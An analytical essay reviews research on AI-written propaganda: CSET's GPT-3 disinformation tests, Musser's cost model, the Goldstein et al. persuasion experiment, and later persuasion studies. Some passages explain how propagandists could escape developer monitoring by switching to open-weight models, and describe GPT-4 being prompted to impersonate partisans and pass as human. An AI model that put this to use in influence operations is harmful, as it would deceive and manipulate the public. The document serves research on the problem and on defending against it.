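# How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda? The Goldstein et al. experiment and the evidence since

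## CSET's forecasts of automated propaganda and what it would cost

Propaganda is communication meant to shape other people's perceptions in the sender's interest. It may be true, false or misleading. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions, and most of its output is propaganda. Governments run these operations against foreign publics and their own citizens. Between 2016 and the start of 2023, Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred influence operations from dozens of countries.

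Language models, AI systems that generate text in response to a written prompt, became good enough to matter for propaganda around 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Much of the early research on what propagandists might do with them came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

The definitions above come from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which lists three aims that an operation may have: to persuade people of a view, to rouse people who already hold it, or to distract them from something else. Distraction doesn't require persuasion. A government that floods a hashtag with chatter may be satisfied even if nobody believes it, as long as it keeps people from reading an embarrassing story. Experiments on how persuasive a text is therefore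 address only part of what propagandists do.

### The Internet Research Agency and the supply of text

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, ran the best-known influence operation of recent times around the 2016 US presidential election. A US grand jury indicted the company and twelve people who had worked for it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* (2018), the IRA had hundreds of employees, an annual budget of millions of dollars, and departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. In July 2016 more than 80 employees worked on its "translator project", which dealt with the United States. The staff ran hundreds of social media accounts under stolen or invented American identities, bought political advertisements and paid real Americans to stage rallies. After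 the election they organised two rallies in New York on the same day, one for the president-elect and one against him. These are all allegations, and the indictment contains no claim that the operation changed the election result.

An operation like this needs a lot of text because someone has to write posts for each fake American, day after day, in language that fits the persona. SC Media observed that at the time of GPT-3, propagandists could produce meaningful manipulation only as fast as their staff could write it.

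Operators who put little effort into the writing tend to get caught. Pasting the same message into many accounts saves labour, but platforms look for duplicated messages. Goldstein and colleagues describe the Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence that published articles under the names of invented journalists. Some articles under one name were plagiarised from articles under another, and an editor at another publication asked about it, got an odd answer and started to investigate. People linked to the IRA later tried hiring real freelancers for their front publications, and the freelancers looked into who was paying them.

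### What GPT-3 could do in 2021

In May 2021, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of whether GPT-3 could take over some of this writing. OpenAI gave them free access to the model, which it had not yet opened to the public. They tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | How it did |
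|---|---|---|
| Narrative reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very well, with little human help |
| Narrative elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Well, and consistently after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) |
| Narrative manipulation | A news article over again, with a new slant | Reasonably well, in a small test |
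| Narrative seeding | Material for a new conspiracy theory, in the manner of the QAnon movement | It copied the style easily; nobody knows how followers would respond |
| Narrative wedging | Messages to particular racial, religious or other groups, to provoke action or widen divisions | Credible messages within minutes, with human help |
| Narrative persuasion | Arguments to change people's views on an issue | Survey respondents changed their positions, with human help |

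Length was GPT-3's main weakness. For the elaboration task, the researchers gave it headlines from three newspapers and used their own classifier to check whether each resulting article matched the newspaper's style. Articles for the *New York Times* matched only 52% of the time, according to an interview with Lohn that CSET carries, and a fine-tuned copy of the older, smaller GPT-2 did considerably better. For the manipulation task, they had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press stories with a strong positive or negative slant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's (2021) report on a talk by Lohn and Musser, readers rated the rewrites as less authentic than the originals, but the two still thought them good enough to seed fake news stories.

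In the table, "with human help" refers to a human-machine team, in which a person writes prompts for a model and selects or edits its output. Most of the later work depends on this idea. Keeping the outputs that serve the purpose and discarding the rest is called curation. A curator can be useful without great skill. In an article about a 2020 protest near the White House, GPT-3 referred to "Mayor Trump", an error that anyone who had glanced at the news could have fixed. The CSET researchers corrected such slips and showed the article to colleagues. Breaking Defense reported that most of them had trouble telling whether a person or a machine had written it.

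For the persuasion task, the researchers supplemented their own judgement of the text with a survey of around 1,700 people. GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against two policies, withdrawing US troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers picked which ones to use. Among respondents who read five messages against sanctions, the share opposed to sanctions was double that in the control group. (The doubling comes from CSET's own summary; Breaking Defense, reporting on a CSET event that September, said respondents were 50% more likely to oppose sanctions.) Either effect is large for five short messages, but a doubling is hard to judge without the starting share, since going from 10% to 20% is a much smaller shift than going from 30% to 60%. Musser also warned that nobody knew how long the effect would last. The survey compared GPT-3's messages with a control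 group, not with human propagandists' work, so it didn't show whether switching to GPT-3 would make propaganda more persuasive. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) later made that comparison with real Iranian and Russian texts.

In a passage quoted in Axios's *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the CSET team concluded that no autonomous system of the day could replace the whole of the IRA, but that a human-machine team could produce messages of moderate to high quality at a much greater scale than before. They considered their results a low-end estimate because a hostile government would have more money and fewer scruples than a university centre.

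### The 2023 joint report

CSET then joined OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, to look further ahead. They held a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021 and published a report by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues in January 2023. The report groups its predictions by actors, behaviour and content, a scheme common among disinformation researchers.

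The authors expected more actors to run propaganda campaigns. If writing costs less, people who could never have afforded an operation like the Internet Research Agency could run a campaign, and propaganda-for-hire firms that automate would gain an edge. There was already a small precedent. In October 2019, Idaho asked for public comments on a change to its Medicaid programme, and a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

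On behaviour, they expected existing tactics to grow in scale, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others. They also expected new tactics, above all chatbots that argue with targets one at a time. On content, they thought models would help most where the propagandist has a poor grasp of the target's language or culture. Models can also phrase the same point in many ways, which would remove the copied text that investigators use to find many campaigns.

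They were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less confident about how. They also disclosed that several of them worked for AI developers, which might influence their views.

The most useful part of the report for judging all this is a list of what a propagandist needs in order to succeed with a language model. There must be a model capable of producing realistic text. The propagandist must have reliable access to it, and some means of distributing what it writes, which in practice means accounts, websites or willing publications. Finally there must be an audience that comes to believe the message. The authors drew up the list to find places where a developer, platform or government could step in. It serves equally well for laying out the case that language models are dangerous in this respect, once cost is added to it:

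1. Language models can write persuasive text.
2. Text from a human-machine team is cheaper than text from human writers alone.
3. Propagandists can get hold of the models.
4. They can put the text in front of an audience.
5. The audience changes its mind.
6. So language models raise the risk of large-scale political manipulation.

Premises 1 and 5 need different evidence. A survey in which people read an article at a researcher's request and answer a question about it a minute later can support premise 1. Premise 5 concerns someone who scrolls past the article among many other posts, hears the opposite from a friend and soon forgets both. Evidence on premise 5 is thin, and Goldstein and colleagues cite conflicting cases. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed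 it, though some may have come to believe it for other reasons. However, researchers compared Twitter users who had and had not interacted with IRA accounts in late 2017, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Misuse risk means the *added* harm that people with bad aims can do because an AI system is available to them, and propagandists already had writers before GPT-3. Cheap text should let them do much more if a lack of text was holding them back, but if they were short of something else, they would just have more excellent posts than they could distribute. Lohn suspected that they were seriously short of accounts. In the talk that Infosecurity Magazine covered, he pointed to the large number a propagandist would need and argued that defenders should concentrate on accounts, since they had little hope of recognising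 the text. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* gives the same advice.

### Musser's cost model

Premise 2 is the easiest to check, because it comes down to arithmetic. Some AI researchers had doubted it, on the ground that propaganda was already so cheap that a model which needed human supervision might save nothing. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, set out to settle the matter for short social media posts. The model has five main quantities:

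- *w* is the hourly wage of a propaganda worker.
- *L* is the number of posts that a worker can write from scratch in an hour.
- *α* is how many times faster the worker can prompt the model and review an output than write a post.
- *IC*, the inference cost, is the price of having the model generate one output.
- *p* is the share of outputs that are usable, if need be after a light edit.

A post by a human writer costs w/L. With a model, the worker gets through αL outputs in an hour, so reviewing one output costs w/(αL), and generating it costs IC on top. Only a share p of outputs are any good, so the team has to pay for 1/p of them to get one post. The human-machine team is therefore cheaper whenever

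(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L.

The joint report contains a rougher version that leaves out the price of the model. In that version, the team costs less than human writers alone if α is greater than 1/p. For example, if one output in five is usable, a worker has to review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

Troll farms do not publish accounts, so Musser estimated w and L from press reports on Russian operations. The IRA's job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 a reporter from the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* passed an interview at Cyber Front Z, which offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift. An earlier report on the IRA suggests a slower pace of five or six tweets an hour. Averaged over these ranges, the estimated cost of a human-written post is $0.44.

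Suppose that a worker reviews posts five times as fast as he or she writes them, that the model costs one cent per output, and that 75% of outputs are usable. Reviewing an output then costs a fifth of the $0.44 it costs to write a post, or $0.088. Adding the model's one cent gives $0.098 per output, and dividing by 0.75 gives about $0.13 per usable post. The team saves about $0.31 per post, or about $3 million over ten million posts. It would break even if about 22% of outputs were usable ($0.098/$0.44), so the model would still save money if only a quarter were.

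Musser ran this calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. The break-even point averaged 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. The saving over ten million posts, again with 75% of outputs usable, averaged $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from α, for which Musser had to borrow a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who use code-completion tools. Nobody knows whether trolls can check tweets as quickly as programmers check code. Still, a team is cheaper over most of the range, and premise 2 looks safe for short posts. For long articles, where GPT-3 was weaker, p might be much lower.

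It is less clear how much the saving matters. Ten million posts is a lot. In the data that Twitter released on state-linked operations between October 2018 and December 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey passed that number, and Russia had about five million. Those figures are surely undercounts, but at five million posts the worked example saves about $1.5 million over three years, which a state would hardly notice. One report put the IRA's budget for 2014 alone at $10 million. The more worrying case is a propagandist with a fixed writing budget, who gets more than three times as many posts for the same money. Musser's model covers only the writing, though. It leaves out whether the posts reach anyone, which is premise 4, and the upkeep of a network of fake accounts, which can cost more than the text.

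### Monitoring and open-weight models

The calculation so far assumes that nobody interferes with the propagandist's use of the model. But a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and ban those who misuse it. To account for this, Musser adds two quantities: λ, the probability that the developer detects the misuse at any one output, and P, the propagandist's cost of regaining access. Musser estimates that regaining access takes a worker half an hour to two hours, which costs $6.84 on average. Monitoring therefore adds Pλ/p to the cost of each usable post.

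In the worked example, a detection rate of 1% adds about nine cents, raising the team's cost from 13 cents to 22, still half that of a human writer. The saving disappears at a detection rate of a little over 3%, or 4% in Musser's simulations, with an interval from 0.9% to 12%. A rate of 10% would eliminate the saving in nearly all of the simulations, but Musser thought such a rate extremely hard to achieve in practice, as he wrote in a companion piece for CSET.

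These figures assume that a propagandist who gives up on the monitored model goes back to human writers. They could instead switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and whose developer cannot monitor its use. In the worked example, an open-weight model with 70% of its outputs usable instead of 75% would cost 14 cents a post instead of 13. Once monitoring adds more than that difference, the propagandist switches, and better detection has no further effect. Monitoring can therefore add at most roughly $90,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. Musser's simulations give a higher ceiling of $740,000 for a similar case, with a very wide interval, but even that is a quarter of the saving.

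A propagandist would not need to build a model. Musser assumed that $600 would buy enough fine-tuning to bring an existing open model to 85% usable output. The fine-tuned model would then cost less to use than an equally good monitored model with a detection rate of 0.1%, for any campaign above about 130,000 posts. Training a perfect model from scratch for $4.6 million would be worth the cost only for campaigns above about 410 million posts.

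OpenAI's summary of the joint report likewise expected propagandists to move to open models if developers restricted the best ones. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) traces the texts of one real campaign most likely to open-weight Llama 3 models. Propagandists do not always choose open models, though. By 2023, researchers had found networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's stock refusals, presumably because their operators had used a monitored model without reading its output.

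Musser's wages and prices date from 2023 or earlier, and the one-cent figure for the model is high even for then. If the model in the worked example were free, a post would still cost 12 cents, because about nine-tenths of the money goes to the reviewer. Removing the reviewer would bring the cost down to around a cent, but in 2023 Musser considered that unlikely for most campaigns, except those that aim only to distract. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that fully automated production is now within reach, even with small models that run on the propagandist's own machines. Its main test measured how consistently a model keeps up an invented character, which is a large part of what a reviewer would otherwise check, but not whether anyone finds the character convincing.

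## The experiment: GPT-3 against real Iranian and Russian propaganda

Musser's model gives the price of a usable post on the assumption that the post works as well as one by a human writer. Josh Goldstein of CSET and four colleagues at Stanford University tested that assumption for longer texts in a survey experiment, which they ran in December 2021 and published in February 2024. They compared articles by GPT-3 davinci with articles that Iranian and Russian propagandists had published online. They chose articles over tweets because longer texts were the harder test for the model.

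### From propaganda article to survey question

The researchers began with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long. Journalists or other researchers had exposed each as part of a covert campaign from Iran or Russia, probably aligned with the state. For each article the team wrote a thesis statement, one plain sentence giving what they took to be the main point that the propagandist wanted readers to believe. The six claims were roughly these:

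- Most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.
- US sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped Washington control businesses and governments in Europe.
- The US faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify bombing an air base.
- Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.
- The US attacked targets in Syria to get control of an oil-rich region.
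- Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

Several of these claims are false and others are debatable, so a respondent who agrees with one does not necessarily believe something false. The experiment measures persuasion, whether or not the claim is true.

The border-wall article probably came from Endless Mayfly, a network of fake websites and invented Twitter users. *Burned After Reading* (2019), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, attributes the network with moderate confidence to Iran or someone aligned with it. The operators registered misspelt versions of well-known news sites' addresses, copied the sites' designs and posted false stories, often in faulty English. Once a story had spread, they deleted it and redirected the link to the real news site. *Iran linked disinformation effort had personal touch* (Satter, 2019) quotes the headline "Saudi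 Arabia funds the US Mexico border Wall" from a site imitating *The Atlantic*. That headline matches the thesis statement of the border-wall article, and a policy brief by Goldstein and colleagues links to Citizen Lab's report as a source of propaganda articles.

To get GPT-3's version of such a story, the researchers gave it a prompt containing the one or two sentences that made the story's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated topics. The sentences supplied the topic, and the articles served as models of style and structure. GPT-3 then produced a title and an article. Because every run gives a different text, the researchers collected three articles per topic, 18 in all. They discarded any text shorter than 686 characters or longer than 1,936 to keep the lengths close to those of the human-written set, and applied no other filter.

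The researchers recruited respondents through Lucid, a survey company that fills quotas to match the US population by region and demographics. They turned away people who failed attention checks at the start and excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 adults. Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements without reading anything on those topics, and these answers served as the control. They then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, one about Syria and one about something else, and rated those thesis statements too. For example, some people rated the border-wall claim without reading an article about it, some after reading the original story, and some after reading one of GPT-3's. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and percent agreement is the share who chose either of the top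 two points. At the end, the researchers told everyone that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain falsehoods.

### How near is "nearly as persuasive"?

Among respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the thesis statement. Among those who read an original propaganda article, 47.4% agreed, a persuasive effect of 23 percentage points. Among those who read a GPT-3 article, 43.5% agreed, an effect of 19.1 points, or 83% of the original's. The other rows of the table show results for simulated human-machine teams.

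| What respondents read | Agreement | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the thesis | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

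For the simplest kind of curation, a person read the 18 articles and checked whether each one made the intended claim in its title or body. Two didn't. Dropping them raised average agreement by 2.1 points, so they must have scored about 19 points below the other GPT-3 articles on their topics (2.1 × 18/2). That gap is as large as GPT-3's average effect, so the two articles probably persuaded almost nobody, and a curator could spot them without having to judge how persuasive they were. The other 16 articles, or 89%, were usable. That is far above the break-even rate of about a quarter that Musser calculated for short posts, although the length filter had already removed some of GPT-3's failures.

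The researchers also edited the prompts to simulate a propagandist fluent in English. The original prompts contained typos and grammatical errors, so they corrected the three example articles and replaced the excerpt with their own thesis statement. The resulting articles were within a point of the original propaganda in persuasiveness.

Neither that gap nor the gap of 1.8 points after curation is statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the articles were equally good, since a small survey can miss a large difference, but this survey was large. Its 8,221 participants each read two articles, which gives 16,442 readings, or about 2,740 per topic. If those readings were split equally among the original, the three GPT-3 articles and the three with edited prompts, each article had about 390 readers, and its score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. I estimated this from the design,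 and the actual numbers may differ somewhat. On that estimate, the edited-prompt articles had between roughly 86% and 106% of the original's effect, and even 86% would be enough for most propagandists.

The averages don't show how much individual articles varied. Most of GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original on the same topic, but two of the three on the border wall and one of the three on Syrian oil were significantly less persuasive. Someone who ran the border-wall prompt once and published the result unread would probably have published one of the weaker articles.

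An article also doesn't have to be good to be persuasive. The psychologist Tom Stafford (2024), who reviewed the experiment in the newsletter *Reasonable People*, reprints one of GPT-3's drone articles. Its last paragraph gives three incompatible death rates for the strikes: more than ten people a day, seven a month and four a week. The Goldstein et al. paper does not identify this article as one of the weak ones.

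Goldstein and colleagues found no large differences in the effects by demographics, party, ideology, news consumption or time spent on social media. In respondents' ratings, GPT-3's articles also did at least as well as the propagandists' on whether they seemed trustworthy, intended to report facts, well written, and written by someone whose first language was English.

The researchers included these questions to address a possible bias in their design. They had decided what the main point of each original was, prompted GPT-3 with it and then asked respondents about it. If they had misread an original, GPT-3's article would match the survey question better than the original did. The ratings avoid this bias because they don't depend on any thesis statement, but they only partly resolve the problem, since a text can seem trustworthy and still fail to convince. The problem is greatest for the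 edited prompts, which contained the thesis statement itself. Some of the rise from 43.5% to 46.4% may come from a closer match with the survey question rather than from better English.

### The best of three

Stafford considers the experiment rigorous. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and shared its data, code and articles, and he is 90% sure that he would get the same results if he repeated the study. But he disputes what the results mean. He draws no conclusion from the 52.7% figure, because testing several articles and discarding the low scorers necessarily raises the average.

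He is right that the figure is inflated, but we can estimate by how much. Suppose that the three articles on a topic are equally persuasive and their scores differ only by luck. The highest score would then be, on average, about 0.85 standard errors above their true value, which is 2.1 points with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the articles do differ in persuasiveness, luck has less effect on which one scores highest, so it can't add more than 2.1 points on average. Subtracting the full 2.1 points leaves 50.6%, which is still above the original's 47.4%.

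The correction for luck should probably be smaller. Choosing the best article raised agreement by 6.3 points, from 46.4% to 52.7%. That is three times the gain luck alone would produce if the articles were equally persuasive, so they did differ. If their true persuasiveness follows a bell curve, a gain of 6.3 points implies that scores on the same topic have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, and sampling error explains only a ninth of their variance. Luck then accounts for about 0.7 of the 6.3 points.

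The remaining advantage is real, but it comes from choosing among drafts rather than from better writing. The researchers picked the winners by looking at the survey results, so a propagandist who wanted the same gain would have to test drafts on readers. The paper suggests crowdsourcing the choice. Human propagandists could also write three drafts and test them, but the experiment included only one of their articles per topic. It's fair to conclude that GPT-3 makes this kind of selection cheaper by making drafts cheaper to produce. The 123% figure isn't evidence that GPT-3 wrote better propaganda than people did, and Stafford grants that the paper's main claims don't depend on that figure.

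### What a respondent's agreement is worth

Stafford's other objections concern the 23-point difference. The control group read nothing, while everyone else read an article asserting a claim and was asked a moment later whether they agreed with it. Respondents with no stake in the issue may reason that the claim might well be true because they have just read it. Others may guess the purpose of the survey and give the answer they think is wanted. Stafford wonders whether such people would bet on their answers or change their vote, and suspects that they are not very involved in the issues.

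The design deals with part of this. The same people gave the control answers and the answers after reading, so a general tendency to agree raises both and cancels out of the comparison. Only 38.7% of respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, and only 52.4% thought it well written, whereas people who were simply trying to please would presumably have rated it higher. Still, respondents may have deferred to a claim they had just read, and the experiment can't separate deference from conviction without a further control group.

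How much does this matter for the comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists? It is tempting to say that it doesn't, because any bias that affects both sets of articles equally cancels when one subtracts one from the other. The gap of 3.9 points is indeed safe. The ratio isn't. If *b* points of each effect are mere compliance, GPT-3's real effect as a share of the original's is

(19.1 − b) / (23.0 − b).

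If there was no compliance, GPT-3's effect is 83% of the original propaganda's. If compliance accounts for 10 points of each effect, the real effects are 9.1 points for GPT-3 and 13 for the propaganda, and the share falls to 70%. If it accounts for 15 points, the share is 51%, which makes GPT-3 about half as persuasive as the propagandists. A bias shared by both therefore makes them look more alike than they are. The share falls less for the edited-prompt articles, to 92% and 88% in the same two cases, because their measured effect was so close to that of the originals. The case for "nearly as persuasive" is therefore stronger when a competent person edits GPT-3's prompts than when no one does.

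Another problem is that the survey measured agreement immediately, while propaganda is worrying mainly if its effects last. If half of each effect fades within a week, the original propaganda's effect falls to 11.5 points and GPT-3's to about 9.6, which is still 83% of the original's. Forgetting would therefore make the 23 points a poor measure of lasting change, but it would barely affect the comparison unless people forget machine-written articles faster.

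The topics probably made persuasion easier. In an interview for *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), published by Stanford HAI, which funded the experiment, Goldstein noted that these were foreign-policy issues on which people may know little and have no firm view. He expected weaker effects on matters such as a choice between two candidates for office. Michael Tomz, the political scientist on the team, replied that small effects can matter because small margins often decide elections. That is true, but the experiment did not measure effects on votes. Its lack of subgroup differences may not carry over to elections either, since Republicans and Democrats may react alike to an article about Syrian medical supplies and very differently to one about their own candidate.

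The choice of topics is defensible because the propagandists picked them. Of the 118 Endless Mayfly headlines that Citizen Lab could make sense of, 61 mentioned or alluded to Saudi Arabia. An operation meant to make Americans think less of an ally they rarely think about doesn't need to change the minds of committed partisans.

Propaganda needs readers, and the survey supplied them. Citizen Lab found 44 shortened links to the network's content that recorded clicks. They drew 21,686 clicks in total, over three-quarters of them on three links. One of its researchers told Satter that most of the stories got "almost no organic buzz", and the group could not determine whether the operation had swayed opinion. In the survey, articles from campaigns like this one raised agreement by 23 points among people who had to read them. Hanks (2024), in *Study*, quotes Goldstein's warning that realistic articles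 have little impact on "news websites that nobody visits", and that the use of AI in a campaign does not prove that the campaign works.

The same evidence suggests that the propagandists were not especially skilled. Citizen Lab judged the Endless Mayfly campaign "neither strikingly clever" nor particularly sensitive to its audience's culture. A model could match such writers without matching a good speechwriter, and in their policy brief Goldstein and colleagues ask for comparisons with expert human persuaders. Weak propagandists are still the right benchmark for misuse, since they are among the people who might switch to a model. *Generative propaganda* later made a closer comparison, between articles that one state-backed site ran before and after its operators started using AI.

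Stafford goes further, citing Hugo Mercier, who argues that propaganda has mostly let people voice what they already believed and shown them what their government would accept. Mercier sees no good evidence that it ever changed anyone's mind. The experiment is weak evidence against this view, because some respondents endorsed claims they would not otherwise have endorsed, at least while answering the question. Stafford's more modest conclusion is easier to accept. He says that GPT-3 could write text that blends in with the propaganda already online, and that it is unclear whether the effort of writing was holding propagandists back.

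### The lower-bound claim

Goldstein and colleagues say their estimates may be a lower bound on the "relative persuasive potential" of language models, for two reasons. First, newer models such as GPT-4 had outperformed GPT-3 on related tasks by the time the paper came out, and should write propaganda that is at least as persuasive. Second, each respondent read only one article per topic, whereas a propagandist could use a model to show people many articles making the same claim in different words. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before. The propagandist could also spend the money saved by using a model on fake accounts and convincing websites.

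The word "relative" matters here because repetition makes human-written propaganda more persuasive too, so it favours AI only to the extent that AI makes repetition cheaper. The September 2024 policy brief drops the word and says the experiment "likely underestimates the persuasive potential" of language models. This claim is bolder and less secure. Better models and repeated exposure would raise the effect above 19 points, but it would be reduced by readers who skim, forget, already have an opinion or never see the article. The experiment doesn't show which of these influences is stronger, so the effect of AI propaganda outside a survey could be smaller than 19 points.

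The argument that better models will write more persuasive propaganda is more convincing when it is limited to the text itself. Researchers can easily test it by giving a stronger model the same kind of task and surveying a new sample of readers, as several teams have since done.

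## Later experiments with stronger models

Researchers have since tested models from GPT-4 to the early-2026 generation. Their results broadly support Goldstein and colleagues' prediction that better models would persuade at least as well as GPT-3. For single texts, however, the newer models have gained little over human writers. The larger gains have come from conversation, where the model can answer the reader.

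Few of these experiments used propaganda. In most of them, a model argued for an ordinary policy position, such as a change to the minimum wage, and the participants lived in the country concerned. Most later researchers also averaged people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas Goldstein and colleagues counted the people who agreed with a claim. A ten-point effect on such a scale could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in five moved by fifty. It is therefore not comparable with GPT-3's 19 points, and the lower number is not evidence that models have become less persuasive.

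### Single messages

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, used material closest to that of a real influence operation. In May and June 2025, they showed each of about 27,000 people in 27 European countries eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Half the items were false, either adapted from known misinformation or made up to resemble recurring false stories. The researchers also had GPT-4o write its own versions from the headlines, each with an image. Respondents didn't know whether a person or GPT-4o had written each item.

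On a four-point scale of how real an item seemed, false items written by people averaged 2.12, and those written by GPT-4o averaged about 2.18. True items averaged 2.60. Readers could tell true from false to some extent, but authorship made almost no difference to what they believed or were willing to share. The researchers had expected people to find the AI's items less believable. They didn't measure opinions about the war before and after, so we know only that GPT-4o's fakes pass for news about as well as existing ones do.

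In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and eight US political consultants write messages of under 200 words for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Among 4,955 Americans, GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for these positions and by 2.4 points when arguing against them.

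GPT-4's advantage came entirely from right-leaning messages. On the claim that elections are rigged, for example, it was 4.1 points more persuasive than the consultants, but on left-leaning messages they were about equally persuasive. All the consultants were Democrats, and although their right-leaning messages were just as long, they may have been worse at arguing for views they reject. That weakens the claim that GPT-4 beats experts, but it makes the comparison more relevant to propaganda, because a troll farm's staff also have to write for causes they don't share.

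The researchers also tested impersonation by telling GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to pass as human. On average, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were no more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary messages, and readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Messages about rigged elections were a partial exception, as they were 4.3 points more persuasive in the voice of the reader's own party than in that of the other party. The researchers had forbidden GPT-4 to name its party, a cue that real impostors can use.

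In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are more persuasive. In the spring of 2024, 25,982 US adults each read either one message of around 200 words on a domestic policy issue or no message. The messages were written by people or by one of 24 models that varied widely in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. On average, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points to the persuasive effect (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, multiplied by ln 10).

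That estimate may still be too high for the largest models. A curve that flattens sooner fitted the data slightly better, and it predicts that a model a hundred times larger than the assumed size of the biggest ones tested would gain only 1.25 points. A model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models at the time. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, which earlier research had shown to be persuasive.

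The reason is probably that some models failed at the basic task, as GPT-3 did in the two articles that missed their thesis statements. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, on topic and on the right side of the argument. Models that averaged two or less out of three persuaded nobody, and once the researchers accounted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. This is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense. A better model leaves the propagandist fewer failures to discard, and the largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further in this way.

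### Labels and warnings

One proposed remedy is to label AI-written text, as the European Union's AI Act requires. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Some respondents were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

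Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0. A label might therefore remove up to about a sixth of the effect, but probably not more. The word "expert" in the label may have made the messages more persuasive, since it lends authority to a machine as well as to a person. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors, so the experiment tested honest advocacy. A propagandist would leave off the label anyway, and a platform could add one only after recognising the text as AI-generated.

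Warning people that AI may be used to manipulate them may work better than telling them that AI wrote a message. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political chat, some participants received a warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. The paper estimates that warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, without significantly lowering trust in AI generally. That estimate may be too high, because the pooled reduction was about 2 points against an average change of 8.4 points without a warning, which is closer to a quarter. Saying which side the model would take added no significant protection. A covert operator would not issue the warning either, but a school or a platform could give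 it in advance without having to detect anything.

### What conversation adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To measure how much conversation adds to persuasion, they had some participants read a fixed 200-word message by the same model instead. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. This implies that the fixed messages moved readers by about 7 points and the conversations moved participants by a little over 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

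Other studies have not found this advantage. In two American studies on controversial issues, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, and the British sample was large enough to detect a three-point benefit.

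Post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text, accounted for most of the gain in persuasiveness in the British experiments. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Prompting a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence also raised the effect, from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point.

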